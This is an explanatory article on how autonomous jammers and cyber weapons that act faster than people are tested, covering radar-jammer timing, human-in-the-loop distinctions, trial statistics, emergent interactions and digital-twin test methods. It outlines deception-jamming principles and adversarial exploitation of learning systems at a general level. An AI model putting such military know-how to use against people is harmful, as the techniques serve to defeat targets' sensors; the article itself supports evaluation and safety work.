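# Testing autonomous electronic-warfare and cyber weapons that act faster than people

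## What are these systems, and why must they act faster than people?

Electronic warfare is the use of the electromagnetic spectrum, from radio waves to visible light, to sense, disrupt or deceive an opponent and to protect one's own use of it. Cyber operations pursue similar ends through computer networks. Both fields include systems that detect something and respond to it without a person approving each response. For example, a jammer may select its own signal against an enemy radar, or software may cut an infected computer off from its network. The usual reason for this design is speed. A radar pulse can last a millionth of a second, which is too short for an operator to assess it and respond. The need for speed is less clear-cut in computer networks, where some intrusions leave defenders half an hour to respond and others half a minute.

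### The three parts of electronic warfare

American joint doctrine, in *JP 3-85* (2020), divides electronic warfare into support, attack and protection. Support means searching for transmissions, intercepting them, and identifying and locating their sources, so that a commander can recognise a threat at once. Attack means using electromagnetic energy, or missiles that home in on a transmitter, to weaken or destroy an enemy's ability to fight. Its most familiar form is jamming, which means deliberately radiating energy to reduce the enemy's use of the spectrum. Protection keeps one's own equipment working despite interference, for instance with a radio that changes frequency or a radar that varies the timing of its pulses.

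People often confuse electronic protection with electronic attack used defensively. A jammer that shields an aircraft from a missile counts as attack because it denies the enemy the signals that guide the missile. A radar that hops between frequencies to escape that jammer counts as protection.

### One exchange between a radar and a jammer

A radar finds an aircraft by sending out a short pulse and timing the echo. In *Detection and Measurement of Radar*, Sanders (2005) gives typical values of one microsecond (a millionth of a second) for the pulse and one millisecond for the interval between pulses. In *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026) simulated a more agile radar. Each pulse has four three-microsecond sub-pulses, each of which can use any of three frequencies. The radar sends a thousand pulses a second at a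 target 100 km away.

The pulse takes about a third of a millisecond to arrive. The jammer's receiver picks it out from other signals and measures its frequency, which modern equipment can do within tens of nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The jammer then selects a response and transmits it, so the jamming travels back to the radar with the echo.

That response can take several forms. As IEEE's *Radar countermeasures* explains, spot jamming concentrates power on one frequency, while barrage jamming spreads it over many. Deception jamming stores the radar's pulse, alters it and sends it back. If the jammer delays the copy by one microsecond, the radar detects a false target 150 metres farther away than the real one, because light travels 300 metres in that time and the radar halves the distance to account for the round trip. Shifting the copy's frequency makes the radar calculate a false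 speed.

Liu and colleagues score each sub-pulse by the ratio of the echo's power to everything that obscures it:

SINR = P_R / (P_0 + m × P_J)

Here P_R is the received power of the radar's echo, P_0 is the background noise and P_J is the jamming power. The term m is 1 if the jammer is on the radar's frequency and 0 if it is not, so jamming on the wrong frequency has no effect. In one of the paper's examples, the radar sends four sub-pulses at offsets of 6, 14, 14 and 22 MHz, and the jammer transmits at 6, 6, 14 and 14 MHz. The jammer trails the radar by one step, a lag of three microseconds, so it disrupts only two of the four sub-pulses.

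These figures come from an academic simulation. They indicate only an order of magnitude, because militaries keep the response times of fielded jammers secret. Not all jamming needs to react this quickly. A person can order barrage jamming and leave it running, although it puts less power on each frequency.

### Threat libraries, and signals held back for war

In the established design, a jammer selects its response by looking up the signal in a threat library, a stored list of known enemy signals, each paired with a prepared countermeasure. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes airborne systems that must identify a radar before they can apply the technique programmed for it. It warns that this method becomes less effective as radars become digital and their behaviour becomes harder to predict.

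In remarks quoted by The National Interest, Arati Prabhakar, who ran DARPA from 2012 to 2017, said that an aircraft's crew would be exposed in a conflict if they met a waveform missing from the aircraft's library. In peacetime, an intelligence aircraft records the new signal, a laboratory analyses it, and a software update reaches the fleet months or even years later. That delay may have shrunk since, but the pressure on libraries has grown. Kevin Plaks, a DARPA official, argued in 2022 that anyone can now build a jammer for a few thousand dollars, and Isby (2022), in *Software-defined technology is 'democratising' electronic warfare, says DARPA official*, reported that such a pace of change could make libraries obsolete.

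Even with faster updates, a library can only include signals that somebody has recorded, inferred or stolen. Armed forces keep some signals and procedures, which doctrine calls wartime reserve modes, hidden until they need them. *JP 3-85* describes these modes as useful because opposing commanders do not know or understand them beforehand. If a radar has never transmitted in its reserve mode within range of a foreign receiver, the library probably has no entry for that mode, and the first recording comes from battle.

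Cognitive electronic warfare uses software that tries to work out a response to signals it has not met before. DARPA set four steps for its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme: isolate the unknown radar signal from surrounding signals, deduce what threat the radar poses, synthesise and transmit a countermeasure, then assess from the radar's observable behaviour whether the countermeasure worked. The last step is delicate because a jammer cannot see the enemy's screen and has to rely on outward signs, such as a change in how the radar transmits.

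The term "cognitive" covers a range of techniques. *T&E of Cognitive EW* (Tate, 2020) lists several kinds of machine learning, as well as expert systems, which follow rules that people wrote. Some cognitive systems keep learning during use, while others learn only in the laboratory and stay fixed once in service.

### Two cases from computer networks

American doctrine treats operations in the electromagnetic spectrum and in cyberspace as separate but related, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Convergence of Cyberspace Operations and Electronic Warfare*. They overlap because a transmitter built for electronic attack can also deliver data into an enemy network.

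Some defensive systems try to stop an intruder who controls one computer from moving to others. Monitoring software on the machine detects unusual behaviour, estimates how likely an intrusion is, and isolates the machine by blocking its connections to the rest of the network. This is most useful if it happens before the intruder reaches a second machine. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to do so in 2025, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. The company sells automated defences and the figures are its own, so they deserve some caution. They also describe criminals, and military intruders may well be quicker or far more patient.

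An offensive program inside an opponent's network has to find its target and act before the defenders notice it and cut it off. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports, from the same research, a criminal intrusion in which data began to leave the network within four minutes of the break-in. An attacker could supervise that over a live connection, but not if the program had spread beyond reach or was on a network with no outside link.

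Experts disagree about whether such attacks call for defences that act alone. Yagub Rahimov, the security specialist in Sinkewicz (2026), *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses*, holds that defences led by people may struggle against coordinated swarms of AI programs, though he sees no cause for panic. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, rejects the premise in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). He points out that self-spreading attacks go back to 1988, and that the measures that defeat even the fastest of them are old and need no AI. Hutchins is right about the history, and his point shows a difference between cyber defence and electronic warfare. A well-prepared network can limit an attack before anyone reacts. Preparation helps an aircraft crew too, but once a radar is tracking them, a person or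 machine has to respond to its pulses as they arrive.

### The time budget

A time budget is how long a system has to respond before the response loses its value. To assess whether a person can respond in that time, it helps to consider reaction and judgment separately.

In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), 1,469 people pressed a button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen, a task that required no choice. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after correction for equipment delays.

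Research on drivers taking over from automated cars offers a civilian comparison for how long considered judgment takes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to make their first deliberate input, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers can start to steer before they understand the road. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* describes an experiment in which people had to watch a traffic scene for 7 to 20 seconds before they could reproduce its layout, and for 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. An operator facing an unfamiliar signal could easily need longer.

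| Event | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Jammer measures a radar's frequency | tens of nanoseconds | Liu and colleagues |
| Radar may change frequency (one sub-pulse) | 3 microseconds | Liu and colleagues |
| Radar sends its next pulse | 1 millisecond | Sanders |
| Person presses a button on seeing a shape | 0.21–0.23 seconds | Woods and colleagues |
| Driver makes a first deliberate input | 2.72 seconds on average | Liang and colleagues |
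| Viewer can reproduce a traffic scene | 7–20 seconds | *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* |
| Intruder reaches a second machine | 27 seconds at fastest, 29 minutes on average | CrowdStrike |
| Intruder starts copying data out (one case) | within 4 minutes | SecurityBrief |

The jammer has to act faster than a person can, because the simulated radar sends more than two hundred pulses before a person can press a button. In the network cases, people are sometimes fast enough. An analyst with 29 minutes can investigate the alarm and approve the isolation, but with 27 seconds, the analyst can do this only if already looking at the right screen.

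### Three kinds of speed

"Faster than people" runs together three properties that need not occur in the same system.

Reaction speed is the delay between a signal and the response to it. A jammer with a fixed library can react extremely quickly without ever learning anything.

Volume is the number of decisions in a given time. Defense One's *The Air Force Doesn't Know How to Test Its Future Robotic Wingmen* reported in 2016 that ALPHA, an air-combat program from the University of Cincinnati, could revise its plan for four aircraft every 6.5 milliseconds, or about 150 times a second. A person could study any one of those plans but could not keep up with all of them. Volume is also the better argument for isolating machines on a network automatically, because an analyst who spent one minute on each of a thousand alarms would need nearly seventeen hours, even if the deadline for any single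 machine were long.

Adaptation speed is how long a system takes to change its behaviour in response to what it encounters. Liu and colleagues simulated a radar that learns to counter jamming. Against a jammer with fixed habits, their best method needed about 8 pulses to reach a consistently good signal. Against two jammers that responded to the radar's recent choices, it needed roughly 1,200 and 2,200 pulses, or about 1.2 and 2.2 seconds at a thousand pulses a second. A standard reinforcement-learning method, which learns by trial and error, needed 200,000 and 1.2 million pulses, or about three minutes and twenty minutes. So a system can react in microseconds and still learn slowly enough for someone to notice that its behaviour is changing.

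### The person's place, and two kinds of testing

With a person *in the loop*, the system waits for approval before each action. With a person *on the loop*, it acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it, though not necessarily in time. US policy calls such a weapon operator-supervised. With people *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene once the system has started. The labels also depend on which action is meant. For example, an officer who authorises an hour of jamming over a stretch of coast is in the loop for that order, but is out of the loop when the system sends each pulse.

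Test and evaluation means trying a system out and judging from the results whether it works, is safe and suits its users. Developmental testing happens during design, to find faults and check the system against its specification. Engineers might, for example, feed recorded radar pulses to a jammer on a bench and time its replies. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the system under realistic conditions. An aircrew might fly against radars that behave like an enemy's. Tate points out that operational testing evaluates a system "as it is today", but a system that learns in service keeps changing afterwards.

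### Which of them are weapons?

US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...". The definition does not require an explosion, and *JP 3-85* counts electromagnetic attack as a form of fires, the military term for using weapons on a target. On this reading, a jammer that selects which radar to jam qualifies. Cyber weapons are harder to classify, partly because the 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, excludes cyberspace capabilities.

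Other definitions are narrower. The United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons settled on systems able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which would exclude most jammers and cyber weapons. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard require that the system's purpose be to exert kinetic force against a physical entity. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) object that this is out of touch with modern war, in which jamming and cyberattacks are central. Jamming often denies a capacity, such as navigation, across a whole area, and it is hard to see what physical entity it strikes. They also find the American wording too broad, since it could include a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and posts messages to them.

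The broader reading seems better for offensive jammers and offensive code, which are meant to damage an opponent's ability to fight. It doesn't fit frequency hopping or isolating a machine on one's own network well, because neither engages an enemy target. The label determines which rules apply, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much harm a fault could do. *JP 3-85* lists frequencies that friendly forces must never deliberately jam, including international distress channels, and a jammer that strayed onto one could cause deaths whichever definition is used.

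## Why does ordinary weapon testing fall short?

Ordinary weapon testing relies on sampling. Testers list a weapon's tasks, choose a measure of success, identify conditions likely to affect it, such as range or weather, and test the weapon under a selection of them. They then infer how it would perform under the conditions they didn't test. If a missile hits its target at 10 km and at 20 km, physics gives good reason to expect a hit at 15 km. According to *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), the same steps apply to systems that make their own decisions, but the standard techniques for carrying them out become less effective.

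How far ordinary testing falls short depends on the system. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a study from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) see no new testing problem in a car's anti-lock brakes, which compare an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold. A jammer that looks up pulses in a short, fixed library is probably closer to the brakes than to a cognitive system, even though it reacts in microseconds. New testing problems arise when a system combines many inputs, builds an internal picture of its surroundings and works out a response that nobody specified in advance.

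### Too many situations to list

Suppose ten factors affect a jammer's response, including the radar's frequency, its pulse interval, the terrain and other nearby transmitters, and each can take ten values. That makes ten billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take about 317 years. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of combinations for autonomous systems in the billions to trillions.

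Testers of ordinary weapons cannot test every condition, so they choose a well-spread sample. This works if performance changes smoothly between the sampled points. But software trained on examples can change its output abruptly after a small change in the input, and there may be no physical model to predict where this will happen. Sparrow and colleagues therefore doubt that the usual statistical designs can guarantee adequate coverage. They also point out that choosing a representative sample requires knowing how often each situation will arise, which testers probably don't know even before an enemy interferes.

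The Department of Defense still recommends statistical test design, though only as one source of evidence among several. A well-designed sample finds faults more efficiently than a haphazard one, even if it cannot show how a weapon behaves under conditions between those tested.

### Different responses to the same input

A cognitive jammer's response to a pulse may depend on earlier pulses, how it has classified the radar and how much power it has left. Some designs also randomise their choices because an opponent can exploit a predictable pattern. A tester who repeats an input may therefore get a different output, which does not necessarily indicate a fault.

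Testers have to repeat each trial because results vary randomly. If a jammer responds correctly nine times out of ten, five repeats will all succeed 59% of the time, so five successes are weak evidence that it is reliable. Hidden memory causes a worse problem, because a failure may occur only after an hour of particular signals, and any number of repeats from a fresh start would miss it. To reproduce such a failure, engineers have to restore the system's internal state, which they can do only if it was recorded.

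### Behaviour that changes after the test

Test results apply to the software version that was tested. The Department of Defense expects software updates as often as weekly or even daily, and any update can change behaviour that testers have already checked.

A system that learns in use changes even without an update. The guidebook warns of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning displaces nearly all of the original training. A jammer that spent months among surveillance radars might lose its response to a missile-guidance radar it had encountered only in training, and nothing in its daily use would reveal the loss.

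As a compromise, Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting the system learn in service but not act on what it has learned until people have examined the lessons. This keeps the tested behaviour in force but gives up much of the benefit of learning in defence against cyberattacks that change too fast for people to direct the response, an area where they report particular military interest. They also suspect that systems which learn without labelled examples may be easier to build than to assess.

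### An opponent who adapts

Unlike bad weather, an opponent can study a weapon before trying to defeat it. An opponent who captures a jammer, or records enough of its responses, can search for inputs that the jammer handles badly. The Department of Defense warns that small, clever changes to an input can deceive machine-learning components, and that there may be no operator to notice that the result makes no sense.

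A test against a fixed list of enemy techniques goes out of date. Porter and colleagues propose instead measuring how quickly an adversary can find a way to exploit the system and how quickly its owner can counter it. Suppose the adversary needs 30 days to find a new weakness after each repair, and the owner needs 90 days to repair it. The system is then exposed for 90 days out of every 120. If the two times are swapped, exposure drops to 30 days out of every 120.

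This seems the right quantity, but it is hard to measure because a friendly team has to play the opponent, and its speed is only a guess at the real opponent's. Porter and colleagues also accept that, at first, the measurement would mostly reflect how fast industry can respond.

### No agreed right answer

Suppose a jammer stops transmitting during an engagement. It may have failed, or stopping may have been the best available move, since some missiles home in on jamming. Porter and colleagues call for methods that distinguish brilliant decisions from mistakes, and expect the need for them to grow as systems become more sophisticated.

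Scoring only the outcome is crude, because an aircraft can survive a bad decision if the missile malfunctions. Sparrow and colleagues instead divide a decision into perception, reasoning and selection. A jammer might misidentify a radar, which is an error of perception. It might identify the radar correctly but wrongly infer that it is still searching when it is already guiding a missile, which is an error of reasoning. Or it might get both right but choose a response that protects its own aircraft while exposing the one it is escorting, which is an error of selection. All three errors can lead to the same loss, but each needs a different fix. To tell them apart, testers need access to the system's internal workings and a specification of what it should represent internally. They may not get that access. Porter and colleagues report that companies' proprietary claims have already prevented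 testers from seeing inside several otherwise transparent systems.

Some shortfalls are inherent limits or trade-offs rather than errors. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects vehicles by their motion. If it misses a fast vehicle, engineers should be able to fix it. When it looks for slow vehicles, objects moving in the wind cause false alarms, and raising the detection threshold to remove them makes the radar miss real targets. A stationary vehicle may look exactly like its background, in which case no adjustment helps. Radar engineers know which case they face, but for many autonomous systems no theory predicts which problems are easy and which are hard. Software that isolates infected computers involves a similar trade-off, since a more sensitive setting stops more intruders but also cuts off more healthy machines.

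Requirements often don't settle whether a system should pass a test. In an example from the Department of Defense, engineers specify that a robot arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp a tool. A person would understand what they meant, but a tester who applies both rules literally has to fail an arm that correctly grasps the tool, because the tool is an object. As of 2018, according to Sparrow and colleagues, researchers could assess decisions within a specific scenario but had no theory for assessing the quality of decisions in general.

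### How many clean trials would be enough?

Even if testers agree on what counts as a failure, they still have to decide how many trials without one would justify confidence. Let p be the highest failure probability they will accept, and suppose that each trial is independent of the others. A system that fails with probability p succeeds with probability 1 − p, so it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. A worse system has a smaller chance. Testers want an unacceptable system to have at most a small chance, α, of passing:

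(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(α). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a weapon's failure probability is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials without a failure (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2, rounded up). At one flight a day, that is more than eight years of testing. Testers who decide beforehand to tolerate one failure need 4,742 trials.

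Halving p doubles the number of clean trials needed. Sparrow and colleagues note that the military accepts systems containing explosives or propellants only after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million. By the formula, demonstrating even the looser limit would take about three million clean trials. Sparrow and colleagues call such testing infeasible, and testers of explosives already rely on analysis where counting trials cannot work.

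The formula is attractive for software because a simulator can run 2,995 trials in an afternoon, but its result depends on assumptions that autonomous electronic-warfare and cyber weapons tend to violate.

Repeated trials add evidence only if they are independent. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the software responds identically every time it meets the same scenario. Those 3,000 trials provide no more evidence than 30. If all 30 scenarios produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure probability is below about 9.5%, nearly a hundred times the intended limit. Testing more copies of the system does not help much. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to share their failure modes, so a whole force could fail at once.

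**Stable conditions.** The failure probability depends on the mix of situations a system faces. Suppose a jammer always fails against one rare signal, which makes up one in 10,000 of the test cases. The jammer has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 trials, and a pass would be correct, because its average failure rate is well below the limit. But an opponent who discovers the signal can transmit it every time, which raises the failure rate from one in 10,000 to 100% without any change to the jammer.

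The calculation assumes that the system stays the same throughout the trials. If engineers update the software after 2,000 clean trials, the remaining 995 support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about three in a thousand. The engineers may correctly argue that the update left the relevant code alone, but that argument relies on their knowledge of the design, not the trial count. If a system learns during the trials, each trial tests a slightly different system, and there may be no single failure probability p to estimate.

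### Events too fast to watch

Speed also makes these weapons harder to test. The simulated radar in the last section could change frequency every three microseconds, too fast for anyone on a test range to follow its exchange with a jammer as it happened. Instruments have to record the exchange so that testers can reconstruct it afterwards.

Small clock errors can spoil the reconstruction. If the radar's recorder and the jammer's recorder disagree by ten microseconds, the logs may show the jammer responding to a frequency change that had not yet happened. The recordings also take up a lot of storage. Capturing one gigahertz of spectrum takes at least two billion samples a second, and at two bytes per sample an hour fills more than 14 terabytes. Recording only selected events saves space, but testers then have to guess beforehand which events will matter. They also need to record the jammer's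 internal states, because its transmissions don't show why it acted as it did. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the recording equipment must fit within tight limits on space, weight and power. Porter and colleagues would build the recorder into the system from the start, so that exercises and real missions also yield test data.

Fast systems can also drive each other into states that neither would reach alone. For example, friendly jammers on two neighbouring ships might each be programmed to transmit with 20% more power than any unidentified signal they receive. If each mistakenly treats the other's signal as unidentified, and they take turns making one adjustment per millisecond, their power will rise more than a hundredfold in 26 milliseconds, unless the hardware reaches its limit first. Tested alone on a bench, either jammer would have stayed at its starting level.

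Engineers call this emergent behaviour, which arises from the interaction of parts and which nobody designed into any one of them. Porter and colleagues want testers to try autonomous systems together, both live and in simulation. The number of possible encounters grows quickly, since 20 systems form 190 pairs, and groups of three or more add to that. Enemy systems matter most but are seldom available for testing.

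### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

In one documented case from the stock market, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost 1,000 points in 20 minutes on 6 May 2010, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The American futures regulator (CFTC) and securities regulator (SEC) jointly produced the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Their staffs traced the fall to a mutual fund that was selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures tied to the S&P 500 share index, to hedge against losses. The fund's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and soon began to resell them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few long-term buyers had appeared. Between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. the futures fell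 about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

The fund's program followed its instructions, and a trial in a calm market would probably have found nothing wrong with it. People also could not rely on what they saw at the time, because for more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more (ForexLive, 2010). Regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days and the final report after nearly five months. Although they had trading data and could interview the participants, Euromoney's *Securities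 trading* reported that their explanation did not convince everyone in the business.

The mechanism of the market crash is a good parallel for jammers and cyber weapons because programs reacted to one another in a loop that no one had planned, and people had to work out the cause from records. But the crash took minutes, so it is not evidence about loops that run in microseconds. A person's decision to sell set it off, on a day when the market was already falling. A single case also cannot show how often such loops occur.

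In other ways the military problem is harder. The exchange could pause trading for everyone, but no neutral party can pause both a jammer and an enemy radar. Investigators are also unlikely to get the enemy's logs. Most share prices rebounded within minutes, whereas the loss of an aircraft is permanent. The closest military match is probably two friendly systems interfering with each other, since one commander can impose limits on both and collect both sets of records.

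### From the 2016 workshop to the 2025 guidebook

American testers have been discussing these difficulties for a decade. Ahner and Parson reported on a 2016 workshop about testing autonomous systems. Porter and colleagues cite that report on the need to check that training data, simulations and test environments are realistic. They class it with other works that offer high-level recommendations, and aim to give testers more practical methods.

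Sparrow and colleagues concluded in 2018 that testers could not show that a complex autonomous system is dependable by treating it as a black box and scoring its missions. Testers would have to record the system's internal decisions and combine all the available evidence into an argument that it is dependable. The researchers thought test tools might keep pace with systems that had only a little added autonomy.

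IDA then identified ten recurring challenges and matched them with existing or possible new test methods. This analysis became the basis for a Defense Acquisition University course that opened in September 2019. Many programme offices did not yet see the problem as theirs. Porter and colleagues recount that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre had itself counted several hundred that did. Worries about budgets or politics may have discouraged answers.

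The 2025 guidebook retains most of the earlier list. Its 13 challenges include vague or untestable requirements, black-box components, achieving adequate test coverage, changing missions, and systems that learn in use, which it describes as not yet widespread. It recommends methods ranging from simulation to monitoring during operation, but does not claim that they guarantee success. It covers systems that act physically in some way, and lists electronic warfare and cyber operations among the nonphysical actions they may take. That scope includes a jammer on an uncrewed aircraft, but appears to exclude a program that exists only on a computer network.

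## How are electronic-warfare systems that learn tested?

Testers use the same settings for a jammer that learns as for other electronic-warfare equipment: computer simulation, a laboratory with real hardware, an anechoic chamber, an open-air range and military exercises. The later settings are more realistic, but testers have less control and can run fewer trials. Learning makes testing harder in all five settings, because the jammer's opponent has to react to what the jammer does.

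### From simulation to exercises

In a pure simulation, the jammer and everything around it are software. Testers can run many copies at once, faster than real time, so they can try far more situations than in any other setting. They can also include enemy equipment that no test range has. In the fiscal year 2025 edition of *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) asks for more simulated threats in the Joint Simulation Environment, partly so that the Navy and Air Force can run tests that they can't run on ranges because of technical limits and secrecy.

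A simulation may leave out the noise and distortion that amplifiers and filters add to pulses in a real receiver. Software that learned from clean pulses may misclassify distorted ones.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the real equipment to a computer that simulates the outside world. The test includes the receiver's noise and the processor's actual response time. The test has to run in real time, so an hour of simulated battle takes an hour. Engineers often feed the signals in by cable, which leaves out the antenna and the aircraft around it.

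An anechoic chamber is a room whose walls absorb radio waves, and the largest can hold a whole aircraft. Testers can transmit to the installed jammer through its own antennas without anyone outside receiving the signals. They can check whether the fuselage blocks an antenna, or whether the jammer disturbs the aircraft's own radar. But the aircraft stands still, a few metres from the transmitters, so equipment has to imitate the delays and frequency shifts of a distant, moving enemy.

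In open-air range tests, the aircraft flies, signals cross real terrain, and a crew operates the system. These tests are complex and expensive, and the ranges are in high demand, according to C4ISRNET (2025). Testers get few trials and can never repeat a flight exactly.

Exercises add many more units and transmitters, so they offer the best chance of catching friendly systems that interfere with one another. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, wants testing to continue into training and operations. But exercises exist mainly to train people, and the data can be poor. The fiscal year 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* reported that the quality of aircraft position records varied between ranges, and sometimes between aircraft in the same event, which made it hard to reconstruct what had happened.

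Even an exercise relies partly on simulation, because nobody fires live missiles at the crews. Software calculates in real time whether a simulated missile would have hit an aircraft and, if so, removes that aircraft from the exercise. The result for a jammer therefore depends on how well the software models jamming, and DOT&E still listed that modeling as needing work in 2025.

Testers also have to decide what to test in each setting. Jeremy Twaits of the test-equipment maker NI suggested in Mobility Engineering in 2022 that simulation may be enough to test how a system makes decisions, while testing direction finding probably requires real sensors. He would reserve the most demanding settings for cases where failure is likely or severe. NI sells equipment for the laboratory stage, but the advice is sensible because no range could host every test.

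### Why a recording is not enough

The simplest way to test a jammer is to play it a recording of a radar. The signal is real and testers can repeat it exactly, so this works well for testing whether the jammer recognizes the radar. But it is a poor test of learning, because the recording stays the same whatever the jammer does.

A recorded radar might happen to change frequency just after the jammer under test tries a new technique. The jammer may learn that the technique caused the change, although the recording would have been the same with the jammer switched off. In another run, the jammer may abandon a good technique because the recording shows no reaction to it. In both cases, the test fails to measure the jammer's performance, and the jammer learns something false.

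An open-loop test uses radar signals that don't change in response to jamming. In a closed-loop test, a simulated radar receives the jamming, processes it as a real radar would and changes its next transmission accordingly. To build the simulation, engineers have to model what the radar transmits, how it detects and tracks targets, and how it protects itself from jamming.

With an open-loop transmitter, testers can measure whether the jammer identified the radar, how long it took and whether it chose the intended countermeasure. But they cannot measure how much error the jamming caused in the radar's estimate of the target's position, how often the radar lost its target, or by how much a missile would have missed. These effects on the radar and missile matter most when a jammer invents its own countermeasures, because there may be no intended countermeasure to compare with.

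A simulated enemy that reacts also has to be fast. DARPA's *DRBE* describes the Digital Radio Frequency Battlespace Emulator, a simulator in which many radars and jammers are meant to interact in a closed loop. DARPA wanted a delay of less than ten microseconds from input to output. An emulator that needs five microseconds to process a signal can hide the delay if it is simulating two systems at least 1.5 km apart, because a real signal would take at least that long to travel between them. At shorter simulated distances the signal arrives late, and the radar places its target too far away.

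DARPA also wanted at least ten petaFLOPS of computing power, which is ten thousand trillion operations a second, or about 50 billion in five microseconds. The emulator needs this many because it must calculate how each transmission reaches every other system, including how the signal reflects and shifts in frequency.

The simulated signals also need enough detail. Many simulators describe each pulse with a short record of properties such as its frequency, length and arrival time. Twaits warns that such a record may not capture every waveform an adaptive enemy could use. Simulating the wave itself, sample by sample, preserves the detail but requires much more data.

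DARPA announced in *Off to the races* (2025) that it had built the world's largest high-fidelity, real-time virtual range for radio-frequency systems, and that the first system would move to a Navy laboratory in late 2025. The system fills only a few server racks, though it needs extra power and cooling. The announcement does not give the finished system's delay or the number of transmitters it can simulate, so outsiders cannot compare it with the original goals.

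### Combining real hardware with a digital twin

A fast simulator still has to resemble the real equipment. In *Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, Zurn and Arndt (2023) propose testing a learning system on both real hardware and a digital twin. A digital twin is a virtual copy that engineers keep matched to the original. The proposal draws on a working group on cognitive electronic warfare that met five times in 2020 and 2021.

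One example is a hypothetical receiver that warns an aircraft of enemy radars. Its first stage classifies each pulse's waveform, the second sorts overlapping pulses by transmitter, and the third identifies and tracks the threats. A controller decides which frequencies to listen to next. The three stages and the controller all use some form of AI, and engineers have to train and test each one repeatedly throughout the system's life. Doing this only on real hardware would take too long, because hardware cannot run faster than real time.

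The process has five steps:

1. A scenario generator simulates a flight past enemy radars and other transmitters. One model produces the known threats, and a machine-learning model adds waveforms outside the known range. Further software adds the effects of distance, motion, reflections and clutter, and labels every signal with its source. Engineers then check the result against recorded signals and against real ones generated in the laboratory.
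2. Engineers feed these signals into the twin and record what reaches one AI component, such as the waveform classifier. They pair each recorded input with the correct output, which gives them training and test data for that component alone.
3. They train and test the component in the twin, where it can run faster than real time.
4. They repeat the test on the same component in the real hardware, with real radio signals. This is slower but includes the distortion that the twin may have missed.
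5. They put the component back into the complete system and test it in the twin and then on the hardware. If it fails, they look for the cause, adjust the training data and try again. Once every component passes, they retest the whole system.

The order in which engineers train the receiver's stages matters, because each stage's output is the next stage's input. If engineers retrain the waveform classifier, its output changes and no longer matches the data they recorded for the later stages. Where components feed back into one another, engineers have to alternate between them, training each a little at a time.

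During chamber or range tests, a recorder captures the signals that arrive at the system's receiver. Engineers later play these signals into the laboratory set-up and compare how it behaves with how the receiver behaved in flight. Any difference shows where the twin needs correcting.

This design addresses two of the difficulties in the previous section. Testers can look inside the system to tell a misread waveform from a wrong identification, and they can retest with little effort after every update. However, they need access to each component's inputs and outputs, which contractors may not want to give.

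Good training data is also hard to get. Zurn and Arndt cite an estimate that generating, labelling and organising data takes 80% of the effort in building an AI system. Field recordings often lack labels, and engineers cannot always tell which signals were friendly, hostile or commercial. Synthetic signals come with labels but may be unrealistic. The receiver's analogue parts are so hard to model that the proposed twin bypasses them when it generates component data. Engineers would have to add the effects of those parts artificially.

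The example's most important limit for jammers is that it covers only a receiver, which listens without affecting the radar, so an open-loop simulation is nearly sufficient. Zurn and Arndt acknowledge that jammers would be harder. A jammer's twin would also need a convincing twin of the enemy, which engineers cannot compare with an original they do not have. Checks against laboratory signals and range data help less here than they seem to, because if the twin, the signals and the range data all rely on the same mistaken American estimate of a foreign radar, they will agree and still be wrong.

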